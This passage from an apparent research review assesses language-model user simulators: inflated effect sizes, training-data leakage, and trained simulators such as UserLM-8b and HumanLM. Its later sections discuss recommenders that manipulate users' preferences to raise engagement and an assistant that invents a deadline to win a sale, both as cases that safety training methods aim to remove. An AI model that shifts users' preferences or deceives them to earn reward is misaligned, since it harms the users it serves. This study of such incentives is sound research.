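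GPT-4 did much worse on socially sensitive topics. It reproduced 41.5% of the main effects involving race, compared with 76.8% of the others, perhaps because its training discourages answers that would reveal prejudice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference (77.8% and 81.0%), so not all language models show this gap.

### Why simulated effects are too large

Part of the inflation comes from variance compression. Psychologists usually report the size of an effect relative to how much people differ from one another:

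d = (M₁ − M₀) / SD

where M₁ and M₀ are the average responses with and without the treatment, and SD is the standard deviation within each group. Suppose a message raises people's average answer by 0.5 on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is 1.5, so d is 0.33. If simulated participants also move by 0.5 but their answers vary 45% less, the standard deviation is 0.825 and d is 0.61. The effect now looks almost twice as large, even though the message moved both groups by the same amount.

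Cui and colleagues found that simulated responses were less spread out than people's, by about 45% for GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 and 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences between conditions were also larger than in people, by 147% for GPT-4, 234% for DeepSeek V3 and 271% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing the simulated difference by the human standard deviation would correct for the reduced spread but not for the larger error, which is the exaggerated difference between conditions.

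The reason the differences themselves are too large is less clear. One possibility is that a simulated participant attends to every word of a scenario, while a person may skim it. The researchers may also have strengthened the treatment, because in 35.3% of the studies they rewrote the prompt to emphasise an important part of the scenario that a model had ignored. However, neither the reproduction rate nor the amount of inflation differed significantly between GPT-4's results with and without these changes, so rewriting probably isn't the main cause.

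### Whether the models had already seen the results

A model might predict an experiment's outcome correctly because its training text included the published result. Its success would then be weak evidence of how well it could predict the effect of a new message.

The survey archive provides a strong test of whether GPT-4 was recalling published results, because many of its studies had not been published or posted online when the model's training data ended. The journal version reports that the correlation remained high for those studies. GPT-4 could still have learned from earlier work on similar questions, but human forecasters also rely on such work.

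Cui and colleagues made several indirect checks. They showed the models only one condition at a time, without the hypothesis, and found in preliminary tests that GPT-4 couldn't give accurate information about the articles. They also compared reproduction rates for articles the models were more and less likely to have seen.

| Main effects reproduced | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
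| Before 2022 / later | 75.0% / 68.2% | 81.1% / 79.6% | 76.9% / 74.6% |
| Open access / behind a paywall | 73.5% / 65.1% | 80.0% / 86.0% | 77.1% / 67.5% |
| Highly cited / less cited | 72.1% / 73.4% | 79.1% / 82.2% | 74.4% / 78.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the most cited articles, which are most likely to appear many times in a model's training data, had slightly lower rates. But five of the six comparisons in the top two rows point in the direction leakage would produce, so a modest amount of leakage is still possible. The checks are also imperfect, because paywalled articles usually have free abstracts that state the main finding, and the 2022 split suits GPT-4 better than the other two models, whose training ended later.

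Researchers can also test simulators on findings that later failed to replicate. If a well-known result doesn't hold up with new participants, an accurate simulator should not reproduce it, but a model that has memorized the literature might. Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* reports a pilot study that used Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. With personas, the models matched the project's results for 55.6% of the findings that had replicated and 14.3% of those that had not. Without personas, the figures were 16.7% and 0%.

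Recall could explain the lower agreement on failed findings, but so could a general tendency to find effects everywhere. The percentages also suggest that the comparison with personas covered only about 16 findings. The pilot gives reason to worry about leakage but doesn't measure how much there is.

### Persuasion experiments with newer models

Newer models can still predict effects that people don't show. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether a language model could make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives. They had 179 US Republicans read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster. Each headline appeared at random either in its original form or in a version where the model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. Participants rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how willing they were to consider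 its point of view.

The milder words did not affect any of the three ratings real participants gave. But six OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, simulated participants with the same demographic profiles, and every model showed a clear effect, which would have led an editor relying on the simulations to adopt an ineffective change.

In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue instead of just softening the words, which raised conservatives' ratings without putting liberals off. The simulations mostly predicted the right direction, but some predicted effects were significantly too large, and three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. All six also predicted that the rewrite would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side, but the experiment found no such pattern. A simulation can therefore predict the average effect roughly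 correctly and still be wrong about which people the message affects more.

Simulators sometimes underestimate a message's effect instead of exaggerating it. Upworthy, a news website, used to show different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and count the clicks. According to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), an earlier study found that uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39% of the real effect of the headlines.

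This makes a general correction impossible. Halving every prediction would work for a simulator that doubles effects, but on Upworthy, where the simulated effect was 39% of the real one, it would lower that to about 20%. A researcher needs human data from a similar setting to learn how simulated responses translate into real ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) demonstrates such a correction on artificial data in which the true effect was 0.30. The uncorrected simulation gave about 0.75, and the corrected one was almost exactly right. But the data were designed to satisfy the correction's assumptions. With real people, the relation between simulated and human responses could change with a new kind of message, which is when a researcher would most want the simulation.

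### Attitudes and actions

Most of these experiments asked people what they thought. A message can also change what people do, which seems harder for simulators to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on field experiments, which observe people's behaviour in real settings. *The AI interviewer* reports that the models were about 78% accurate across 276 experiments. That is encouraging, but predicting an experiment's outcome is easier than predicting the size of the effect.

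The climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a pro-environmental action. Errors in the predicted effects were largest for action. Individuals' belief and action scores were only weakly correlated in real people (0.11) but more strongly correlated in GPT-4o-mini's simulations (0.39), so the simulated people were more inclined to act on their beliefs. A simulator with this error will overestimate how much a change in belief changes behaviour.

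Li and Ji also edited some messages to see which parts affected the model's predictions. When they reversed the persuasive content of a message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect fell, as it should, by 4.5 percentage points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. The predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3 points when they reversed the persuasive content, and rose by 3.5 when they removed it. The model's predictions about action evidently depended on something other than how persuasive the message was.

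Prompts that make simulated responses more realistic can make predictions of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a developer would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that best matched these people's responses showed the model examples of similar respondents, but it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

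Another prompt, which had the models reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. But it also raised the correlation between belief and action in GPT-4o-mini's simulations to 0.75, even further from the human figure, so that exaggerated link can't fully explain the error. A current model might do better, but a developer would need data on real effects to confirm this.

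### Estimating how preferences would have changed

Reading one message is also very different from using the same system every day. A recommender that fills someone's feed for months can change what they want to see. Training it to keep people engaged over the long run rewards such changes, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict these changes before a recommender goes into use, and to train it to avoid them.

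Their user model isn't a language model. It learns from records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. Preferences never appear in these records, so the method assumes a rule that connects them to choices. If x is an item and u is the user's current preferences, both written as lists of numbers, the value of the item to the user is x · u, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to

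e^(β x · u)

where β sets how consistently the user picks the better item. With two equally common items worth 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

The method has four steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's past choices and estimates their current preferences as a set of probabilities. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.
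2. To test a new recommender, the program has it select some items, uses the network and the choice rule to simulate the user's choice, and adds that choice to the history. It repeats this many times to produce a possible future for the user. Many such futures show how preferences would probably change.
3. The program does the same with a recommender that shows items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the result the natural preference shift, meaning how the user would have changed if no recommender had been steering them.
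4. The designers train the new recommender to choose items that the user would value not only with the preferences they end up with, but also with their initial preferences and their natural ones.

The training goal in the last step is to maximise the average over time of

xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ (xₜ · u₀) + ν₂ (xₜ · uₜⁿᵃᵗ)

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, uₜ is what they want by then under the new recommender, u₀ is what they wanted at the start, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ is what they would have wanted by then with random items. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count.

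Suppose, in an invented example, that a recommender can turn a viewer who likes documentaries into one who likes angry political clips.

| Value of what the viewer watches | Angry clips | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| With the preferences they end up with | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| With their initial preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| With their natural preferences | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.4 | 1.7 |

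A recommender trained only on engagement would be scored on the top row and would show the clips. With the two extra terms, it scores higher by showing documentaries. If it showed the clips, the viewer would enjoy them by the end, but only because the recommender had changed what they enjoy.

### Synthetic users with known preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on synthetic users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly or find out how they would have changed under another recommender. The synthetic users followed an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences that they expect to be easy to satisfy. The researchers also made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so the recommender could perform better by shifting users toward those preferences. They trained the user model on 7,500 sequences of ten choices, without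 giving it the rules that governed the users.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences strongly towards one place. One that maximised only immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly. The table shows two long-term recommenders that the researchers trained entirely on the learned user model. It compares each one's true scores, calculated from the rules that governed the synthetic users, with the user model's estimates.

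| Recommender | Score | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Engagement only | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| With the extra terms | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| With the extra terms | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The extra terms reduced engagement by about 14% but led to choices that the users would also have valued with their initial and natural preferences. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough for a designer to choose between them.

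The estimates were much less accurate for the recommender that manipulated its users. Judged by natural preferences, its true score was −1.83, but the estimate was 1.48, so the learned model gave a positive value to choices the users would have disliked if left alone. Yet the average natural shift the model predicted for 1,000 users looked similar to the true one. The estimate also had the wrong sign (2.05 instead of −1.09) for an engagement-only recommender trained directly on the synthetic users, so the error can't come entirely from recommenders learning to exploit the mistakes of the model they train on.

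Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee the same results with real people. Their experiment shows that a model can learn how preferences change from choices alone, if preferences follow stable rules and the choice rule is approximately right. The method still worked with a somewhat inaccurate choice rule. But real preferences also depend on friends, news and beliefs about the world, which a record of clicks may not contain. Because the method feeds each simulated choice into the next prediction, it could also suffer from the simulation drift that Pohl and colleagues describe.

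People can also disagree about what counts as natural. Random items influence people too, and someone who grows to love jazz because of a good recommendation has not obviously been harmed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because they consider this safer than trying to define every harmful one. The idea is also hard to apply to conversation, since an assistant that replied at random would be useless rather than neutral. Path-specific objectives would need a different comparison, such as an honest assistant.

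### Changes over days and weeks

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) used a mathematical model to study how a recommender might change people over long periods. The recommender is designed as if preferences were fixed, but its recommendations pull people's preferences towards them. In the model, a recommender that mostly repeats what has worked and seldom tries anything new can polarise its users. This result depends on the assumption that people move towards what they see, so it shows a possible danger but not whether, or how quickly, real people change in this way.

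Other studies have followed real users, including two cited by Lankireddy and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that a film recommender offered its users a narrowing range of films over time, and Porcaro and colleagues (2024) studied how music recommendations affected listening habits. Some models also learn from real ratings how tastes change and use this to predict later ratings. Accurate predictions show that a model can forecast what people will choose if the recommender stays the same, but they don't show what people would have chosen with a different one.

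The comparisons between language models and people cover much shorter periods. Cui and colleagues excluded studies that followed participants over time. The conversations Moore and colleagues studied lasted only a few turns, yet many people partly reversed an early change of mind even in that time. A simulator that predicts the average response immediately after a message could still be wrong about the response a week later, when people may have forgotten the message or talked to someone who disagreed with it. A prompted simulator does not naturally forget, because whatever remains in its prompt is as available after a simulated month as after a minute. The designer has to decide what the simulated person remembers, and this decision may largely determine how long the effect appears to last.

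A convincing test would randomly assign people to one of two recommenders or assistants for several weeks and measure their preferences repeatedly, including after they stopped using it. The simulator would receive only the participants' initial data and the records from one group, and would then predict how the other group changed. Neither Carroll and colleagues' experiment nor Lankireddy and colleagues' analysis makes this comparison, so neither shows how accurately a simulator can predict a real person's preferences weeks later.

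## Attempts to make simulators more like people

Combining simulators brings only modest gains, and asking a model for a distribution of answers doesn't produce a simulated user that an assistant can talk to. Researchers have therefore also tried to change how each simulated user behaves, either by training the model differently or by giving it a better description of the person. Most of these attempts improve one part of the simulation but leave another no better or worse than before.

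### Training on what users wrote

Naous and colleagues made UserLM-8b by training Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, to write the human side of WildChat conversations. They did this in four steps:

1. They removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations and set aside about a tenth of the users, half for validation (checks during development) and half for the final tests. This left 343,951 conversations for training.
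2. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted without giving the details. With no goal, nobody could direct the simulator to a particular task, and with every detail, it would only repeat its instructions.
3. They reversed the usual roles. An assistant learns to predict the reply to a user's message, whereas UserLM-8b learned to predict the user's first message from the summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far.
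4. After the assistant's last reply, they added a special marker for the end of the conversation. The model learned to generate this marker at the point where the person had left.

A conversation with two user messages gives three training examples, one for each message and one for the ending. The full set of conversations gave 1,047,930 examples. Naous and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, because simulators trained from assistant models predicted users' words less well.

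They measured these predictions with perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens that real users wrote, and P is the probability the model gave to each one after seeing everything before it. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. The table gives results for conversations the models had not trained on, including some from PRISM, a separate collection.

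| | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, assistant version | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant version | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

On WildChat, UserLM-8b typically gave the user's actual next token a probability of about 23% (a perplexity of 4.33), compared with about 5% for the assistant version of the same model. This is a large improvement, but perplexity only measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. The model always sees the person's real words up to that point, so its mistakes can't build up as they can in a simulated conversation. Perplexity also weights every token equally, so a model that predicts a user's spelling and phrasing well could score well even if it predicted "yes" where the person wrote "no".

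UserLM-8b's opening messages were also as varied as people's. Naous and colleagues took 2,000 opening messages each from UserLM-8b, real users and GPT-4o, and measured how little the vocabulary of the messages in each set overlapped. UserLM-8b scored 94.55%, real users 94.01% and GPT-4o 74.42%. UserLM-8b also kept to its original question in about 95% of trials when the assistant said it couldn't answer and suggested something else, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

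It was much better than GPT-4o at predicting when a conversation would end, with an F1 score of 63.5 out of 100 compared with 1.4. Other results suggest that training on human turns doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned simulator stopped too early, averaging 3.55 turns compared with 4.31 for WildChat users. Most of the prompted simulators went on too long, averaging up to 8.62 turns. The fine-tuned simulator also didn't reproduce people's occasional very long messages. Its longest message in each conversation averaged 137 words, compared with 252 for people.

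### Whether a harder user is a more realistic one

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant. The simulated users asked it to solve maths problems or write short programs. There were 65 tasks, and UserLM-8b had ten conversations for each. GPT-4o's success rate was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that UserLM-8b gives a more realistic estimate of how assistants perform with people.

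However, no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which success rate is closer to the one real people would have. A lower rate doesn't by itself make a simulator more realistic, since a simulated user that typed random letters would reduce it to zero. The simulators' behaviour suggests several reasons for the fall.

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|
| Task information revealed | 85% | about 76% |
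| Required information repeated | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Demands added | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of conversation lengths (turns) | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |

Real users repeat themselves and vary in how quickly they explain what they want, so some of the extra difficulty may be realistic. But UserLM-8b also left out more of the task, and an assistant can fail because the simulated user never mentioned a condition the program has to meet. UserLM-8b's added demands included naming a function "rabbit" and avoiding Python's built-in functions for finding the smallest and largest values. People also make demands like these as part of what they want, but UserLM-8b's could conflict with its assigned task. Even these results depended on extra rules for filtering the small model's output, which the researchers used only in this experiment.

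In a comparison with real people on τ-bench, UserLM-8b underestimated the agent's performance and scored 62.0 on an index of resemblance to people, lower than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute these results to its trouble with complex instructions, and its behaviour supports this explanation. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It also included 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

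UserLM-8b scored only 30.8 for communication style, slightly below GPT-4o's 31.5, even though it was trained to imitate users' style. WildChat users mostly ask a chatbot for help with text or code, and what the model learned from them apparently didn't carry over to playing a customer. A lower success rate is therefore evidence of realism only if it is closer to the rate with real people.

### Staying on task

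These results suggest a trade-off between keeping to a task and writing naturally. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes an attempt to train a model, UserLM-2.0, to do both. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on users' turns from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model takes part in whole conversations, each conversation receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is

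r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant. Otherwise it is 1.
- Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the user's messages convey, according to a language-model judge. The simulator sees a vaguer version of the task than the judge does, so it gains little by paraphrasing its instructions.
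- Naturalness is 1 if a detector, a small model trained to recognise simulated users, thinks the messages are more likely to be real than simulated. Otherwise it is 0.
- Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying every requirement, −0.2 if it ends sooner, and 0 if it never ends the conversation.

Suppose a task has five requirements. A simulated user that conveys four of them, fools the detector and ends the conversation early scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One that conveys all five in polished prose, doesn't fool the detector and then ends the conversation scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

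The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, because otherwise the simulator settled into a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that the detector reliably misclassified. With a detector trained only once, just 11.3% of the final simulator's conversations passed the researchers' naturalness test. When a language model rated naturalness instead, 14.0% passed. Both results were worse than the 42.0% that passed when the researchers left naturalness out of the score altogether.

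The researchers tested the simulators on 2,000 tasks taken from real conversations, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant. They counted a conversation as valid if it had a quality score of 1, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended explicitly and passed the naturalness test. An empty turn is a user message that addresses none of the requirements.

| Simulated user | Requirements conveyed | Passed as natural | Empty turns | Valid |
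|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, another trained simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 31.8% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 18.6% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 6.9% | 80.2% |

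The prompted simulators conveyed most of the task but were easy to recognise as simulators. They also revealed too much at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 70% to 77% of the requirements in the first message, compared with 56% for real users. UserLM-8b avoided this but often left some requirements unstated. In conversations of up to six turns, it had revealed only 68% of the requirements by the end.

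Naous and colleagues treated low word overlap between a simulated user's messages and the summary of its goal as a sign that it reveals the goal gradually. UserLM-8b's overlap was close to that of real users. But overlap is also low when a simulator fails to mention part of its goal, so this result may not show that UserLM-8b reveals its goal as gradually as people do.

UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many valid conversations as the best earlier simulator, and its pace of disclosure was the closest to people's. Its rate of valid conversations was still a little under three fifths of real users' rate, which was 80.2%. The rate fell from 91% on tasks with one requirement to 13% on tasks with seven, where real users' rate was 82%.

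The improvement in naturalness is less certain, because a simulated conversation passed if at least one of three detectors classified it as human. The table shows each detector's average score, where 100 means certainly human.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Trained on all the simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
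| Trained on this simulator alone | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |

The paper's claim that reinforcement learning improved task fidelity without sacrificing naturalness holds for the overall pass rate, but two of the three detectors recognised the final model more easily than the version before it. The detector trained on one simulator is the strictest because it can learn that simulator's patterns. The trade-off between task fidelity and naturalness seems to have shrunk but not disappeared.

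### Modelling the user's state

A person can express the same disapproval by saying "bad idea" or by giving a sarcastic compliment. A model trained to copy wording gets little credit for producing one when the person wrote the other, even though it identified the person's opinion correctly. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a simulator to infer what the person thinks before it writes a response.

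The model learns to describe a person's state along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication (such as whether someone is direct or gives evidence). During training, it reads something a person responded to, such as a news report, along with a profile of that person. It then describes their state on one dimension, for example "disagree with the policy". GPT-5 mini compares several such descriptions with what the person wrote and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning makes the better descriptions more likely. Complete responses are also scored, but scores for each dimension are more informative, because a single overall score doesn't show which part to change when a response has the right stance but the wrong emotion.

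Wu and colleagues trained their simulator from Qwen3 8B. Once trained, it writes out its reasoning about the person's state and then the response. They tested it on six collections of real responses, written by about 26,000 people. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how well each simulated response matched the real one in what it expressed, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100.

| Responses | Best alternative | HumanLM |
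|---|---|---|
| Comments on news videos | 7.92 | 9.55 |
| Book reviews | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Opinions on personal problems | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Comments on political blogs | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Messages to an assistant | 5.83 | 6.08 |
| Work emails | 5.90 | 6.71 |

HumanLM did best on all six collections, but its margin was smallest on messages to an assistant, the setting closest to user simulation. In that collection, the researchers couldn't identify users reliably enough to give the model user profiles. All the scores are low, but it's hard to know how low because nobody measured how well people would match their own responses on a second occasion.

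The models trained only to imitate users' responses did worst overall. Wu and colleagues report that these models copied people's tone well but often took the opposite position. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a simulator can sound more like a particular person without matching that person's views more closely.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write a response to a Reddit post and then compare it with responses from three simulators. Each simulator had received a summary of the person's values and communication style, based on their earlier answers to a few questions. Participants judged HumanLM's response the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained Qwen3 8B with reasoning. This advantage is modest, since random guessing would give about 33%, but it was statistically significant. The paper reports both 55.9% and 68.6%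 as the share of people who found HumanLM's response mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, but only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of participants.

HumanLM did badly when other researchers had it pursue a task. Its index on τ-bench was 46.9, the lowest of the four specially trained models, and in the test of UserLM-2.0 only 0.2% of its conversations were valid. Half of its messages addressed none of the requirements. These tests were unfair to the method because the only available version had been trained on Reddit opinions about personal problems. They do show that training a model on opinions about other people's problems doesn't teach it to pursue a task.

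The training also depends on what a judge can infer from the text. In Meshi and colleagues' shopping experiment, neither a model nor human readers could tell much about how individual shoppers had felt. A simulator rewarded for matching the state a person expressed may still miss what the person did not express.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

Training takes time and expertise, so many developers would prefer to improve the prompt. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced invented personas with profiles of real WildChat users. GPT-4o read each user's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands about how the person communicates, with examples from their messages to show the simulator how far to take each command. One command was to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The researchers added demographic details where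 they could find or infer them. Of the 7,275 final profiles, only 38 described someone aged 55 or over.

To test the profiles, GPT-4o re-enacted 600 conversations, once with only the user's goal and once with the user's profile as well. GPT-4o also judged each result against the real conversation.

| Share judged to match the real user | Goal only | Goal and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
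| Language and style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How they share information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The overall average includes technical knowledge, which already matched almost every time. On the other four dimensions, the average match rate rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. That is a much larger relative improvement than in the overall average, but two thirds of the judgments were still mismatches.

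These figures probably overstate how well a profile predicts a person's behaviour in a new conversation. The profile came wholly from other conversations in only 70 of the 600 cases. In 150 cases, it came entirely from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce, and Zhu and colleagues removed the examples but kept the commands. In the other 380, they removed only the examples that came from the test conversation. A remaining command could have described a user's impatience with one bad answer in that conversation as a habit.

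Zhu and colleagues also show that a directive such as "be angry" is not a reliable way to make a simulator express emotion. Some τ-bench instructions contain such directives, and models follow them very differently. Told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. The researchers compared the original instructions with versions that contained only the task.

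| Simulated customer | Measure | With directives | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out gestures | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Words of frustration | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length (characters) | 1,218 | 514 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Words of frustration | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | Words of frustration | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Zhu and colleagues call this directive amplification. The study has no figures for how real distraught customers write, so it can't show how much frustration would be realistic. Few people, though, write stage directions for themselves in their messages. The effect isn't consistent even within one model. In Zhou and colleagues' persona-prompt experiment, GPT-5-mini became slightly less emotional, although the prompt told it to show frustration.

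Finally, the researchers gave randomly chosen profiles to six models playing τ-bench customers, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's average success rate fell from 48.3% with the task-only version to 45.1% with profiles in the airline tasks, and from 68.4% to 64.9% in the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe the profiles as a "realistic stress test", but they again treat lower success as evidence of realism without comparing it with the agent's success rate with real people.

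The results also varied widely around the averages, from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 15.5. Both extremes came from gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers say ignored the instructions containing the profile. If so, the profiles can't have caused either change, and chance may explain some of the other changes too.

Some of the failures look realistic. A terse customer asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. Another simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but with a hesitant person's profile it agreed to cancel at the first attempt. A hesitant person might plausibly do that, but the simulator abandoned its task. The profiles therefore have the same trade-off as training on users' messages.

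Sampling real profiles also limits a simulation to people like those in the records. Kantharuban and Mueller instead turn conversations into lists of numbers, generate new lists that resemble them, and translate the new lists into commands for the simulator. This can simulate users who were not in the data, but the commands still describe how a user communicates.

### Text, opinions and changes of mind

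None of these projects measured whether a simulated user's beliefs or preferences change as a person's would. UserLM-8b and the WildChat profiles mainly improve how the simulated user writes, and UserLM-2.0 also improves how fully the user explains a task. HumanLM comes closest because its training rewards the right belief and stance, but it predicts what someone thinks when they respond, not how their view has changed.

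Prompted simulators tend to change their minds too readily, perhaps because training has made them agreeable. UserLM-8b might be less prone to this, because it resists distraction and was trained from the start to write as a user. However, declining to change the subject is different from rejecting an argument, and a simulator that ignored good arguments would also be unrealistic.

Rewarding a simulator for staying on task could make changes of mind less realistic. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a resignation letter with three requirements. After she mentions one, the assistant points out that she would lose a bonus by leaving this month, so she decides to wait and ends the conversation. Under UserLM-2.0's scoring rule, a simulation of this would earn at most 0.33 + 1 − 0.2, or about 1.13. If the simulated woman ignored the advice and gave her remaining requirements, she could earn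 2.2. The detector might lower her score for being stubborn, but the rest of the score would be higher. Rewarding this behavior is useful for testing whether an assistant can write the letter, but it makes the simulator worse at estimating how she would react to the assistant's advice.

Summaries of users' goals can also hide changes in their preferences. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal from the entire conversation. Like a persona drawn from a manipulative conversation, the summary may include things the user came to want only because of the assistant's replies.

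Researchers could use Pohl and colleagues' experiment to test these simulators on belief change. They could give each simulator the participants' real starting stances and the comments they read, then measure how often and how far its stance changes. The comparison should include the same model without training on people's messages, to show whether that training improved anything besides the text.

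## Estimating how a user would react without manipulation

Designers could use an accurate simulator to train assistants as well as to test them. Training often rewards an assistant for a result, such as a sale or a high rating, and one way to get that result is to change what the user wants. To avoid rewarding this, designers have to estimate the baseline reaction, which is what the user would have wanted without the assistant's influence.

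### Scoring an assistant as if it had not changed the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that needs this estimate. It divides an agent's surroundings into a delicate state and a robust state. The delicate state is any part that is both "subtle", meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and "manipulable", meaning deliberate action can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no ethical way to rank them and an agent that set out to change them could do damage. The robust state is everything else, and the agent is free to influence it. For instance, a recommender may earn its users' loyalty through good service.

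A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. In simplified notation, the agent's score for an action a is

U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have been after the default action. The "natural" distribution of the delicate state is the distribution of Z(ā). The action's effects on the robust state still count.

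In the savings account case, suppose the assistant earns 10 points if the woman opens the account, and she opens it only if she wants it. She has a 30% chance of wanting it if the assistant describes the terms honestly, and an 80% chance if it tells her about the invented deadline.

| Assistant's action | Chance that she wants the account | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
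| Honest terms | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Invented deadline | 80% | 8 | 3 |

If honest terms are the default action, the path-specific score uses the 30% chance in both rows, so the assistant gains nothing from the deadline.

The objective removes the incentive to change the delicate state but doesn't prevent every change. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

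An assistant could likewise change a user's preferences as a side effect and then act on the new ones. The method is therefore safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

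### What a simulated user would contribute

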